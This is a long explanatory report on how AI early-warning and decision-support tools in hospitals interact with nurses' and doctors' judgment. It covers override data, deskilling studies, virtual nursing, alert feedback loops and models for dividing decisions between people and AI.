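An earlier study of the same index had a stronger design and kept nurses and doctors in the decision. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) covered 9,938 patients at one academic hospital, where an alert prompted nurses and doctors to follow a shared procedure. It used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. The two groups should be almost equally ill,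 so a sudden difference in their outcomes is probably due to the alert. Patients above the threshold were 10.4 percentage points less likely to have a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest.

That study counted a rapid response call as a bad outcome, whereas the New Jersey hospitals set out to produce more calls. Both approaches can be reasonable, because a call may save a patient nobody has noticed but is unnecessary if a nurse and a doctor have treated the patient early. But a shared procedure could also reduce calls just by giving staff another way to respond, without helping the patient, so the fall of 10.4 points is weaker evidence of benefit than a fall in deaths would be.

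### The patient with the dialysis catheter

The best-known account of a nurse challenging an alert comes from Adam Hart of a Dignity Health hospital in Henderson, Nevada. The Associated Press published it in March 2025 (Perrone, *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*). According to the Euronews version, *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), the computer system flagged a newly arrived emergency patient for sepsis, and the protocol required a large dose of intravenous fluid at once. Hart found that she was a dialysis patient whose kidneys could not clear the extra fluid. The supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol anyway. A doctor nearby intervened, and the patient received a slow infusion instead.

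Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* gives more detail and differs on an important point. In this account, Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs, and refused to give it. Instead of fluids, the doctor then ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure. The earlier report does not mention the catheter. Both versions come from Hart's recollection of events a few years earlier, and a hospital spokesperson declined to comment on the case. Both agree that he objected, that his supervisor insisted, and that a doctor changed the treatment.

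The case is a real counterpart to the insulin example, except that Hart's supervisor, unlike the resident, heard the decisive fact and still told him to go ahead. Telling the right person may therefore not be enough if the protocol does not allow that person to act on the information, or if she believes it does not.

One case shows that this can happen, but not how often, or how often a nurse who resists a sepsis alert is wrong and the patient is harmed by the delay. Nurses are unlikely to tell reporters about the times they were wrong. It is also unclear how much the AI was to blame. The woman had dangerously low blood pressure, and neither account mentions whether she had sepsis, so the alert may have been correct. The danger came from a protocol that called for the same treatment after every alert. Kidney failure is usually noted somewhere in a patient's records, so a better system might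 have caught it without anyone looking at her collarbone.

The article also describes alerts that wasted nurses' time. UC Davis Health tried a chest sensor called BioButton on a bone marrow transplant unit for about a year. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, found its alerts vague and said nurses had noticed the sickest patients sooner. UC Davis told Scientific American that it dropped the device because the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. The hospital's statement partly agrees with Beebe's account, and a hospital has little reason to make up a failed pilot.

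Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimated that half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy requires staff to check each one, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. If that estimate is right, the system would be more precise than most of the models described so far, but its false alarms can still exhaust nurses on an understaffed shift. Kaiser replied that its tools support clinicians, that care teams make the decisions, and that it tests and monitors the systems rigorously.

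### What nurses report about power and surveillance

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report the AI Now Institute published in November, draws on focus groups with nurses, a workshop, and a review of industry and news sources. It opens with a day in the life of Susan, a fictional nurse based on real nurses' experiences, who uses at least eight kinds of AI before she goes home. All week she could find nobody able to override the AI scheduling system, so she has to work a shift she asked not to work. During the shift, an alert from a remote nurse interrupts her visit to one patient and sends her to another.

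The institute is both an advocacy group and a research organization, and the report describes the spread of AI in nursing as "rapid, haphazard, and seemingly covert". Susan is a composite character, so her story cannot show how many nurses have her problems. Focus groups are still a sensible way to find out what the problems are, and studies of clinical alerts would miss one of them, a scheduling system that no one on the ward can overrule.

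Wells and Park also write that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools with no guidance on who is responsible for errors. They cite a press release about a survey by National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, and the *Scientific American* article that contains Hart's story, so the three sources are not independent. The union also has a stake in the issue. It has helped organize more than 20 demonstrations, and according to Euronews it wants nurses protected from discipline when they disregard automated advice. That demand suggests that some nurses fear punishment for overriding a system, but it does not show how often hospitals punish them.

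The employers and developers who have replied mostly describe their intentions. Hart's hospital called AI one of many tools that support its teams' judgment without superseding it. Epic pointed to clinical studies in which its sepsis model improved outcomes, and to a second version that it says performs better. These replies do not contradict what the nurses describe, because a supervisor can tell a nurse to follow an alert even when hospital policy leaves the decision to her.

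Nurses also report being watched. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) describes a September survey in which 65% of respondents reported behavioral tracking. The figure depends a good deal on who answered and what they counted as tracking, because an ordinary electronic record already stores the time of every entry. CONCERN would count as tracking under a broad definition, though its purpose is to find sick patients. If nurses see such data as a check on their own work, they may chart to look diligent, and extra readings would no longer signal worry. A nurse who believes management counts her overrides may also make fewer of them, including some that patients need.

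### Why an override is hard to interpret

Developers want to learn from overrides, and some treat each one as a correction to the model. Clinicians override between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study, so there is plenty of data. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), an April paper from the company Altitude, explains why learning from overrides is harder than it looks. It sorts them into five types by the reason behind them. Most of its examples concern SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of drug for heart failure.

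| Type | Reason for the override | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The clinician knows something about the patient that the system does not | The patient admits to not taking a medicine |
| Judgment | The clinician reads the same facts differently | An experienced doctor rejects the drug because potassium is high |
| Workflow | The clinician agrees but cannot act now | There is no time to counsel the patient until next week |
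| Protocol | A local rule takes precedence | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval |
| Capability | The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to act | A nurse practitioner has never started the drug and refers the patient |

Only the first type reveals private information. The second may reveal a flaw in the model or a mistake by the doctor. The potassium example is unfortunate because these drugs tend to lower the risk of high potassium. All five types can look the same in the record because clinicians do not label their reasons.

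Acceptance is also hard to interpret. Singh and colleagues describe a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without thinking about them, and whose agreement therefore provides almost no evidence. People may also agree because it is safer for them. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common, which is consistent with judges feeling less exposed to blame if the decision went wrong. Nurses who follow a sepsis protocol are similarly protected from blame.

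Treating every override as a vote against the recommendation can teach a model the wrong lesson. Suppose that ten clinicians receive correct advice to start a drug. Seven lack the confidence and refer the patient elsewhere, and three experienced ones accept. A model that counts votes will learn to stop giving the advice. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias, and they propose to give each clinician's response a weight that rises with the clinician's estimated capability, *κ*, on a scale from 0 to 1:

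weight = *β*₀ + *β*₁*κ*

With *β*₀ at 0.1 and *β*₁ at 1, a clinician with a capability of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.3, and one with a capability of 0.9 gets a weight of 1. The seven who refer have a total weight of 2.1 and the three who accept have a total weight of 3, so the advice stands.

Estimating *κ* is difficult because the method rates clinicians as more capable when the model predicts their decisions well. A nurse who holds insulin because she can see that there is no meal tray will seem unpredictable if the model has no data on trays. The method may then rate her as incompetent and give her decisions less weight, just when they could improve the model most. Singh and colleagues include a category for private information, and their remedy is to add the missing fact to the model's inputs. But they would infer the type of each override from patterns in the data, and a clinician with unrecorded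 knowledge can produce much the same pattern as one with poor judgment.

Patients' outcomes could help to tell them apart, and Singh and colleagues propose checking the trained model against those outcomes. This check has the same problem as the studies of nurses' worry. If Hart's patient recovered after the doctor changed her treatment, the data would not show whether the fluids would have harmed her. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the check depends on careful causal analysis. The framework grew out of the company's work with clinics, and they have not yet published tests of its predictions.

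They also warn that once a model stops making a recommendation, staff can no longer accept or override it, so no new data can reveal that dropping it was a mistake. Override rates fall, and the system appears to be working better. A hospital that judged its sepsis alerts by how rarely nurses objected could be misled in the same way, because nurses also stop objecting when they learn that objecting does no good.

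## How the human advantage shrinks over time

A nurse who has stopped objecting to a model may still notice things it misses. That advantage can disappear because staff spend less time with patients or get worse at interpreting what they see. It can also disappear if someone gives the model the missing information. A study comparing staff with the model would find a shrinking gap in either case.

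Of the 100 patients with identical records who are due insulin, ten have no meal in front of them. If a nurse looks at the bedside tables and holds the dose for those ten, about one patient in the 100 will have dangerously low glucose. If she stops going into the rooms and relies on the record, about five will. If a camera reports the missing trays to the model, about one will, even if she stays out of the rooms. The nurse has no advantage over the model in either of the last two cases, but about four more patients are harmed when both rely on the record than when the model has the camera's reports.

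### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through relying on a tool to do the work. The best-known medical evidence for it is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. In late 2021 the centers introduced software that marks possible polyps on the live video of the bowel, which was then on or off depending on the date. In the three months before it arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterward, on days when the software was off, they found adenomas in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

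Part of the drop may have come from a change in the patients. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the study. The centers used the freed capacity to examine more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know the reason for more than a third of the examinations.

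Results from days when doctors used the software also suggest a decline. They found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on those days, compared with 28.4% earlier without the software, even though the researchers cite trials in which such software raised detection by about eight percentage points. The doctors may have become worse even with help, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or a gap of this size could be due to chance.

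The drop was also uneven. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors, though the men's drop could be chance. Where doctors or centers started with unusually high rates, those rates may also have been chance results from a three-month period, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge for the centers. The number of advanced adenomas (those most likely to become cancer) found per examination did not change.

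A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had similar software, while they used it, and after it was taken away. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The researchers counted patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, so the rates in the table can be compared within a row but not between countries.

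| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had given it up. They suggest that the effect may be temporary and fade once the software is gone. If so, the Polish doctors were concentrating less rather than losing a skill. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) fits this explanation poorly. It describes a Japanese hospital that put the software in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years, so its doctors presumably alternated between working with and without it, as the Polish doctors did. The Japanese doctors' detection rate without the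 software did not decline.

Neither study is conclusive. The Japanese doctors could have improved through ordinary practice over the three years, which would have hidden some loss of skill. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 millimeters, where a lapse in attention might show up first. In the October review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) treats the Polish result as an early signal and reports no other direct study of skill after exposure to AI, although the Norwegian and Japanese studies had both appeared before the review's final search in August. With those two studies included, the case that experienced endoscopists lose their skill within months looks weak.

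The risk for beginners is that they may never acquire the skill. The seven inexperienced Norwegians did no worse after the software was removed, though three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with such software did better later, but the study included only six doctors.

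Results outside medicine are less encouraging. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a randomized trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. Those who had an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz about the task afterward, and the others scored 67%. The results may differ from those in endoscopy because software that puts a box around a polyp shows a trainee what to look for, while an assistant that writes the code takes away the engineer's practice.

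All the colonoscopy research is about reading images, so it applies to tacit bedside cues only by analogy. A nurse's skill at noticing these cues may be easier to lose than an endoscopist's, because she often never finds out whether she was right to worry, while the endoscopist gets a laboratory report on a removed polyp. But few wards have software that points out a gray face, so nurses still get to practice noticing one, which may slow the loss.

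Losing a skill does no harm if something else reliably does the job. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Years later, surgeons can treat many of those complications without opening it. This example is a fair reply to general alarm about deskilling, but it depends on a replacement arriving. If a hospital lets bedside skills lapse before sensors can replace them, patients who need those skills could be harmed.

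### Less time with the patient

Registered nurses already spend most of a shift away from their patients. *Implications for Virtual Nursing Role Development in Acute Nursing Care* (2026) timed nurses on three general wards in Singapore. On day shifts, direct care took 248 minutes, or 30% of the time they spent on tasks (about 32% without breaks, which the study counted as indirect care). Reading and writing records took 221 minutes. Each nurse had four or five patients and spent 46 minutes talking with them.

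The registered nurses spent 5 minutes taking vital signs. Enrolled nurses, who do most of the washing and feeding, spent 33 minutes on vital signs and twice as long as registered nurses helping patients eat and drink. The person most likely to notice an uneaten lunch is therefore often not the one who gives the insulin, so the first has to tell the second. Registered nurses spent 134 minutes of their day talking with other staff, more than on any other activity.

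Virtual nurses work by video from another room or another city. They admit and discharge patients, teach them about their treatment, and watch for falls. Muir, Maye and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Nursing for the Care of Hospitalized Patients*, surveyed 880 American bedside nurses who worked with virtual nurses. Of these, 57% said virtual nursing did not reduce their workload. While 53% said it improved care, only 11% said it improved care a lot.

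One of the nurses agreed that a virtual nurse could save time by doing the admission interview, "but then you don't really know your patient." Another said that handing over this paperwork left her free to settle patients in and check their skin and intravenous lines. Both could be right, because a nurse learns how the patient normally talks and thinks during the interview, and finds things during the physical check that a camera would miss. Nobody appears to have measured whether the interview or the physical check does more to help her notice deterioration later.

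The most important question is whether a hospital adds virtual nurses to its bedside staff or replaces bedside staff with them. Some nurses in the survey said that managers were counting virtual nurses toward the ward's staffing, which would leave fewer people in the rooms. *Virtual Nursing Pilot in the Inpatient Setting* (Gorbenko, Bailon and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York that went better. Bedside nurses there said they had less paperwork and could finish clinical tasks without interruption. These findings come from interviews with 16 people, including managers and executives, and nobody timed the nurses. One nurse said that a virtual admission could take more than an hour instead of about half an hour when a patient needed an interpreter, so she would do it herself.

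There is little evidence on patients' outcomes. The review *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* cites one retrospective evaluation of virtual nursing, which found no significant difference in deaths, intensive care transfers or length of stay. The estimated death rate was 0.43 percentage points higher with virtual nursing (confidence interval: 0.33 points lower to 1.18 points higher). This result is not evidence of harm, but it doesn't rule out up to one extra death for every 85 patients.

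AI-written handoffs could reduce contact between staff. *Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test* (Hagland, 2026) describes a tool at a children's hospital in Dallas that summarizes surgeons' typed notes for the intensive care nurses who receive the patient. Nurse researchers there evaluated 117 summaries and rated the AI's versions above the surgeons' in seven of nine respects, including thoroughness and clarity. But the AI's summaries were not always accurate or up to date, and nurses probably need those two qualities most when a child arrives from surgery. A mistake in clear prose may also be harder to spot than one in a surgeon's shorthand.

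The summaries preserve what the surgeon typed and may make more of it usable. They cannot include any worry that the surgeon would have mentioned in person but did not type. Hagland does not report that the summaries replaced any conversations, and nurses can still ask the surgeon as long as that remains true. Raters judged the text, and the researchers did not test whether patients did better.

### Where the saved time goes

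Developers often answer that AI gives clinicians time to spend with patients. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, doctors spent 72.6 fewer seconds on documentation per patient when they used an ambient scribe, which would save about 24 minutes over a shift with 20 patients.

Fewer studies track how clinicians use the time they save. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* reports that scribes saved clinicians 13.4 minutes of work in the record for every eight hours of patient care, and that clinicians fitted in 0.49 more visits a week. Over 40 hours of patient care, the saving is 67 minutes, and half a visit would take only part of that. The rest could have gone to longer conversations with patients or to getting home on time. Getting home on time is also a benefit, but it doesn't help clinicians observe their patients more closely.

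*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, which covers 14 emergency departments, links the tools to higher patient ratings of how well clinicians listened. Doctors who look at the patient instead of the keyboard may notice more even if the visit is no longer, but the study did not measure whether they did.

For nurses, the most relevant result is from a study by Ehrler and colleagues, cited in *Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation*. The study timed hospital nurses who charted on a mobile device at the bedside and found that they spent less time on records and more with patients. But *Time Savings* also notes that many studies of speech tools for nurses found no significant effect. Even when nurses do save time, a ward can use it to assign each nurse another patient, so that no patient gets more attention.

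### A weaker reason to look

Even a skilled nurse with time to spare needs a reason to look for more information. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) sets out an economic model in which gathering information takes effort, and people make that effort only if what they find is likely to change the decision. As the AI improves, what they find changes the decision less often, so they have less reason to look.

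Suppose 100 patients are going to deteriorate and a model catches 90 of them. A nurse who makes extra rounds finds half of the ten it misses, so together they catch 95. The hospital then buys a better model that catches 94. Her rounds would now find three of the remaining six, for a total of 97. But if she thinks the rounds are worth making only when they find at least four patients, she will stop, and the total will be 94, one fewer than with the old model. She may still have been reasonable to spend her time on something else.

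Athey and colleagues conclude that an organization that wants people to make the effort may do better to leave the decision to them, or even to invest less in making the AI reliable. The argument is theoretical, and how well it applies to a ward depends on how much of what nurses notice comes from deliberate checking. Nurses also see patients while giving drugs or helping them to the toilet, and they will keep noticing things during those visits however good the model is. But they may stop making extra visits just to check on someone.

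An experiment with recruiters supports the theory. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022), 181 recruiters assessed job applications with help from AI of varying quality. Those with the better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with the weaker one. Budzyń and colleagues cite two medical experiments that also support the theory. Endoscopists moved their eyes less when software was marking polyps, and doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

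The Norwegian doctors, by contrast, took longer to inspect the bowel while they had the software, perhaps because they stopped to check its false alarms. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested the argument at the bedside. A direct test would vary a model's accuracy between wards and count how often staff went to see patients it had not flagged.

### Outcomes that the alerts have changed

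Staff learn from what happens to their patients, and so do models. Once people act on a model's alerts, both learn from outcomes that the alerts have altered. The process is easiest to follow with numbers:

1. A model flags 100 patients. Without treatment, 40 of them would deteriorate.
2. Staff respond to every alert and prevent 30 of the 40 deteriorations, so only 10 patients deteriorate.
3. The nurses see 90 alerts out of 100 come to nothing. They can't tell the 30 patients they saved from the 60 who were never in danger, and they begin to trust the alerts less.
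4. The hospital trains a new model on its recent records. Patients like these now appear to have a 10% risk instead of 40%.
5. If the new model raises an alert only above 20%, it stays silent. Staff no longer treat such patients early, and 40 in 100 deteriorate again.

This is the same problem that led the pneumonia model to treat asthma as protective, except that here the model's own success produced the misleading data. *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (Vaid et al., 2023) simulated the problem with records of about 130,000 critical care admissions. A model that predicted death lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining. The simulation had to assume how well staff respond, so the size of the loss on a real ward is uncertain.

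The same distortion affects nurses' own worry, because when early treatment succeeds, nurses cannot tell whether their worry was justified. A model that prompts early treatment for many more patients makes this more common. Benner's expert nurse learns from cases that overturn her expectations, and she will see fewer of them if someone always treats the patient early.

If staff check less often on patients without an alert, they take fewer readings and write fewer comments, so the record contains less about how deterioration begins in patients the model misses. Later models will then have little training data on the cases where they most need to improve.

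Models that use documentation traces could also reinforce their own predictions. If a red flag from CONCERN leads a nurse to check the patient more often, the extra readings may help keep the flag red, even though she took them only because of the flag. The effect might be small, and the published trial does not show whether it occurred. To detect it, a hospital would have to record when each flag appeared and who saw it, so that developers could separate the readings taken before the flag from those taken afterward.

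### Machines that see and hear the patient

Some of what nurses notice is visible in a photograph. For *Identification of acutely sick people and facial cues of sickness*, Axelsson and colleagues (2018) injected healthy volunteers with either a placebo or a bacterial substance that briefly makes people ill, and photographed them two hours later. Strangers who looked at the photographs could tell the sick from the well slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.62). They rated the sick faces as having paler skin and lips, redder eyes, droopier eyelids and mouth corners, and more swelling.

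These are close to the signs on the Dutch nurses' list, and a camera can record all of them. An AUROC of 0.62 would be poor for an early warning score, but the raters saw only one still picture of a person they had never met. A nurse who saw the same patient yesterday has much more information, and so would a camera that had been running since then.

Software can already get useful information from a face. Bontempi, Zalay and colleagues (2025) trained a program called FaceAge to estimate people's age from a photograph. Cancer patients who looked older than they were tended to die sooner. FaceAge raised doctors' AUROC from 0.74 to 0.80 when they predicted how long patients receiving palliative treatment would live. Doctors have long judged this by eye, and now a model can take it as an input. But the program predicts survival over months, and ward staff need to know which patients will deteriorate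 overnight.

Cameras could also capture movement, and the microphones that hospitals are installing to draft notes could in principle pick up a weak voice or labored breathing. Either would still need testing to show that it adds something to the vital signs, and the chest sensor that UC Davis dropped suggests that it might not. A wearable that takes a pulse every minute fills the gaps between a nurse's rounds, but it gives models more of the same kind of data they already have.

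Cameras still can't pick up several cues, such as the smell of an infected wound or the feel of a cold, damp hand. In the virtual nursing survey, one nurse noted that after a remote admission, two nurses still had to check the patient's skin in person. Nurses also produce information by acting on a suspicion, for example when they ask a follow-up question or help a patient sit up and see how much effort it takes. A robot or a talking assistant might eventually do some of this, but a passive sensor can only record what happens in front of it. Sensors also have no baseline for a patient who has just arrived, while a parent or spouse knows what is normal for that patient.

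When sensors capture the cue, staff lose an advantage but patients may be better off. A camera that detects a missing meal at 3 a.m. helps a patient whose nurse is busy in another room. It will help most where there are too few nurses, but managers there will also be the most tempted to use it as a reason to employ fewer.

Constant recording intrudes on privacy. A camera over the bed films people being washed, and a microphone picks up what they tell their visitors. The patients who could benefit most are often too ill or confused to consent. At Mount Sinai, virtual nurses had to "knock" and get spoken consent before a video visit, and patients in shared rooms could use headphones. Such rules suit a visit with a beginning and an end better than a sensor that is always on. Recording may also miss some of the information it is meant to collect, since patients and relatives can become guarded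 when they know a machine is recording them.

The rules work only if people follow them. One nurse in the survey by Muir and colleagues said she asked the remote observers for privacy, as the protocol required, before giving a patient personal care. She often got no reply and concluded that nobody was watching closely.

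## Ways to divide decisions between people and models

Sensors, virtual nurses and fading skills all change what staff know that is missing from a model's inputs. A way of dividing decisions that works on one ward may therefore fail on another, or on the same ward three years later. Amin and colleagues, who modeled the radiologists' double counting, offer a theory of when a person, an AI or both together should decide.

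### When advice helps and when it hurts

The theory starts with the value of information, which is the most that a piece of information could reduce the expected cost of errors if somebody used it perfectly. If *H* is what the person knows and *A* is the AI's output, the AI's marginal value is what it adds for someone who already has *H*:

*v*(*A* | *H*) = *v*(*A*, *H*) − *v*(*H*)

People make mistakes when they combine the AI's output with their own knowledge, and the paper calls the loss from those mistakes the behavioral penalty. Showing someone the output helps if its marginal value is larger than the penalty and does harm if it is smaller. The AI's accuracy alone doesn't determine whether showing the output helps. A new version that detects blood pressure trends better will score higher on a benchmark, but it adds little for a nurse who has already spotted the trend.

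Amin and colleagues then assume that the person and the AI draw on one pool of equally informative cues. Information overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. The person treats the AI's estimate as independent of her own, so she counts the shared cues twice. The arrangement with the smallest errors depends on the overlap and on how much information the AI has:

| Overlap | Weak AI | Stronger AI | Very strong AI |
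|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Person with AI | Person with AI | AI alone |
| 50% to 75% | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
| Above 75% | Person alone | Whichever of the two has more information, alone | AI alone |

The 75% boundary applies to the case the paper plots, where the person's cues are worth as much as the general knowledge anyone would start with. In other cases the boundary can be anywhere between 50% and 100%.

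In the middle row, where the overlap is 67%, teamwork helps only in a narrow range. The AI's advice does harm until the AI has about 68% as much information as the person, and once it has about 110% as much, it does better alone.

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable if AI keeps improving and people's use of it does not. People who used the AI perfectly would never do worse than the AI alone, so the argument for removing them depends entirely on their mistakes. The theory also simplifies those mistakes. The radiologists counted shared evidence twice, but they also gave the AI's view far too little weight, so the theory's exact thresholds do not apply to them.

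### If the overlap changes

The conclusion assumes that a better AI uses more cues from the same sources. Overlap then stays roughly constant, because a nurse who has a third of the cues the AI can reach will have about a third of those it uses. Amin and colleagues accept that new sensors or changes in how staff work would alter this. They do not spell out that an AI may never become strong enough to do better alone, because it cannot use more cues than it can reach.

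Suppose 100 equally useful cues bear on whether a patient is getting worse, and general knowledge is worth as much as another 50 cues. A nurse who visits the patient has 50 of the 100 cues, and a model that reads the record has access to 60. Both have access to 20 of the same cues. The last column gives the number of cues the model must use to do better alone than the nurse does with its help.

| Situation | Nurse's cues | Cues the model can reach | Shared cues | Overlap | Model does better alone above |
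|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse visits, model reads the record | 50 | 60 | 20 | 33% | 100 (out of reach) |
| Sensors also pick up what the nurse sees | 50 | 90 | 50 | 56% | 65 |
| Nurse stops visiting | 20 | 60 | 20 | 33% | 37 |

In the first situation, the nurse and the model together outperform the model alone, however well the model uses the record and even if the nurse keeps double counting. Automation is therefore not inevitable, but it becomes possible once sensors give the model the cues the nurse notices.

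It also becomes possible if she stops visiting, but the overlap stays at 33%, because overlap measures only how much of the model's information is redundant. A hospital that tracked only overlap would not notice that its nurses had lost every cue the model lacked.

### How far worry should move a model's estimate

Double counting can determine whether a rapid response team comes to see a patient. Suppose a hospital sends the team when a patient's risk of deteriorating reaches 10%. A model puts a man's risk at 1%, but his nurse is strongly worried. In the Mayo Clinic study, strong worry had a likelihood ratio of 17.8. Multiplying the man's odds of 1 to 99 (0.0101) by 17.8 gives odds of 0.18, or a risk of about 15%, so the hospital sends the team.

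The Mayo ratio applies when nothing else is known about the patient, but the model's 1% already reflects his vital signs. If those vital signs are part of what worries the nurse, multiplying by 17.8 counts them twice. The correct figure is the likelihood ratio of worry among patients the model rates at the same risk, which the Mayo researchers did not measure. If it were 4 (an illustrative figure), the odds would rise only to 0.04, a risk of about 4%, and the team would stay away.

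With a likelihood ratio of 4, a clinician's worry changes the decision only for patients whose risk the model puts between about 2.7% and 10%. To change the decision for a patient at 1%, the ratio would have to be 11. So a hospital that uses such a rule needs to know how much worry adds to its own model's estimate, and can't rely on a well-known ratio from elsewhere.

Sending a team to a patient with a 10% risk of deterioration makes sense if a missed deterioration is nine times as bad as an unnecessary visit. A hospital that considers a miss 25 times as bad should send someone at about 4%. It could also send one senior nurse at 4% and keep the full team for 10%.

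### Overrides and advice

In the simplest arrangement, the model decides unless somebody overrides it. This works best when the person who can override the model also knows the decisive fact, and the fact is unmistakable. The nurse is in that position when she sees that lunch has not come and can hold the insulin. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, who caught some of the errors in a faulty score, were in nearly the same position.

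The arrangement fails when people override on weak impressions, as most of the bail judges seem to have done. It also fails when the person who knows the relevant fact lacks the authority to act on it. Adam Hart knew about the dialysis, and the supervising nurse still told him to follow the protocol. A hospital could reduce the first problem by asking anyone who overrides the model what information they have that it lacks. A similar prompt reduced errors in the demand-forecasting experiment. To address the second problem, the hospital needs a rule that lets staff withhold a treatment while they wait for a doctor.

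Alternatively, people can decide while the model advises. Amin and colleagues describe the best case. A disease affects one patient in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. If one of them flags a patient and the other hasn't been consulted, the chance of disease is 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient, it is 83.1%. In this example, the AI is very useful alongside the doctor even though it would be almost useless alone.

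That jump requires the doctor and the AI to make their mistakes independently. An AI that reads the same X-ray as the doctor will often flag the same healthy patients, so their agreement is much weaker evidence of disease. The radiologists' double counting suggests that doctors may not notice the difference. Explanations are not a reliable fix, since Amin and colleagues cite research in which they failed to reduce overreliance and sometimes increased it. They also cite a study showing that updating an AI to be more accurate can make the team of person and AI perform worse, because people rely on the AI more.

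### Handing selected cases to a person

A model can also decide some cases and pass the rest to a person who never sees its prediction, an approach called learning to defer. This prevents the person from counting the same evidence twice, and it saves staff time for the cases where their judgment adds most.

Alur and colleagues show how a hospital might choose those cases. They compared patients with the same risk score among the emergency patients with bleeding. For most scores, doctors' decisions still predicted who would have a bad outcome. This was true for patients just above and below 2, the score at which guidelines recommend admission, and for many at higher risk. Patients near the threshold are good candidates for a doctor's opinion because a little extra information can change whether they are admitted.

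The weakness of letting the model choose which cases to hand over is that it can only use the record. If 100 patients due insulin have identical records but ten have no lunch, the model cannot tell which ten, so it must hand over all 100 or none. Handing over all 100 is sensible if a glance at each bedside table is enough to check, but not if each case takes a doctor half an hour.

A model that refers uncertain cases to people will probably still decide the cases of patients whose records look safe. A nurse's worry is most likely to add new information about these patients. A nurse who sees only the difficult patients also loses her sense of how the others normally look, which makes it harder for her to notice when they change.

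### Putting worry into the model

Staff can enter their worry as an input, as doctors did with the Flemish decision tree for sick children, and the software then weighs it. With enough data, a model could learn that worry carries a ratio of 4 for one kind of patient and 12 for another, so staff would not have to work this out at the bedside.

A system can learn how to divide decisions between people and a model only from cases that record a human judgment, a model output and an outcome. Amin and colleagues cite a proof that, without such joint data, no method is guaranteed to outperform both the person and the model except under restrictive conditions. Transfer to intensive care would be a poor outcome to learn from, because worried nurses help cause these transfers.

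People also differ in how readily they report worry, as the studies of gut feeling found, so a tick in the box would mean different things depending on who made it. A blank box would be as ambiguous as any other blank in the record. Nurses who find that the model discounts their worry may start to exaggerate it.

The most serious failure occurs when a nurse knows a rare, decisive fact. A model learns how well nurses' worry predicts outcomes on average, so it gives the same weight to one nurse's vague unease as to the worry of another who has seen a dialysis catheter. If the resulting estimate is 4%, both nurses are overruled. A language model that read the nurse's reason could tell the two cases apart, but a busy nurse would still have to write it down.

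### Two alarms that cannot cancel each other

With overrides, a person can silence the model. With worry as an input, the model can in effect silence the person. A hospital can instead let either one call for help and let neither call it off. The rare disease in Amin and colleagues' example shows the price. Among 100,000 patients, 100 have the disease:

| Who has to raise the alarm | Sick patients found | False alarms | Share of alarms correct |
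|---|---|---|---|
| Only the doctor, or only the AI | 70 | 999 | 6.5% |
| Both | 49 | 10 | 83% |
| Either | 91 | 1,988 | 4.4% |

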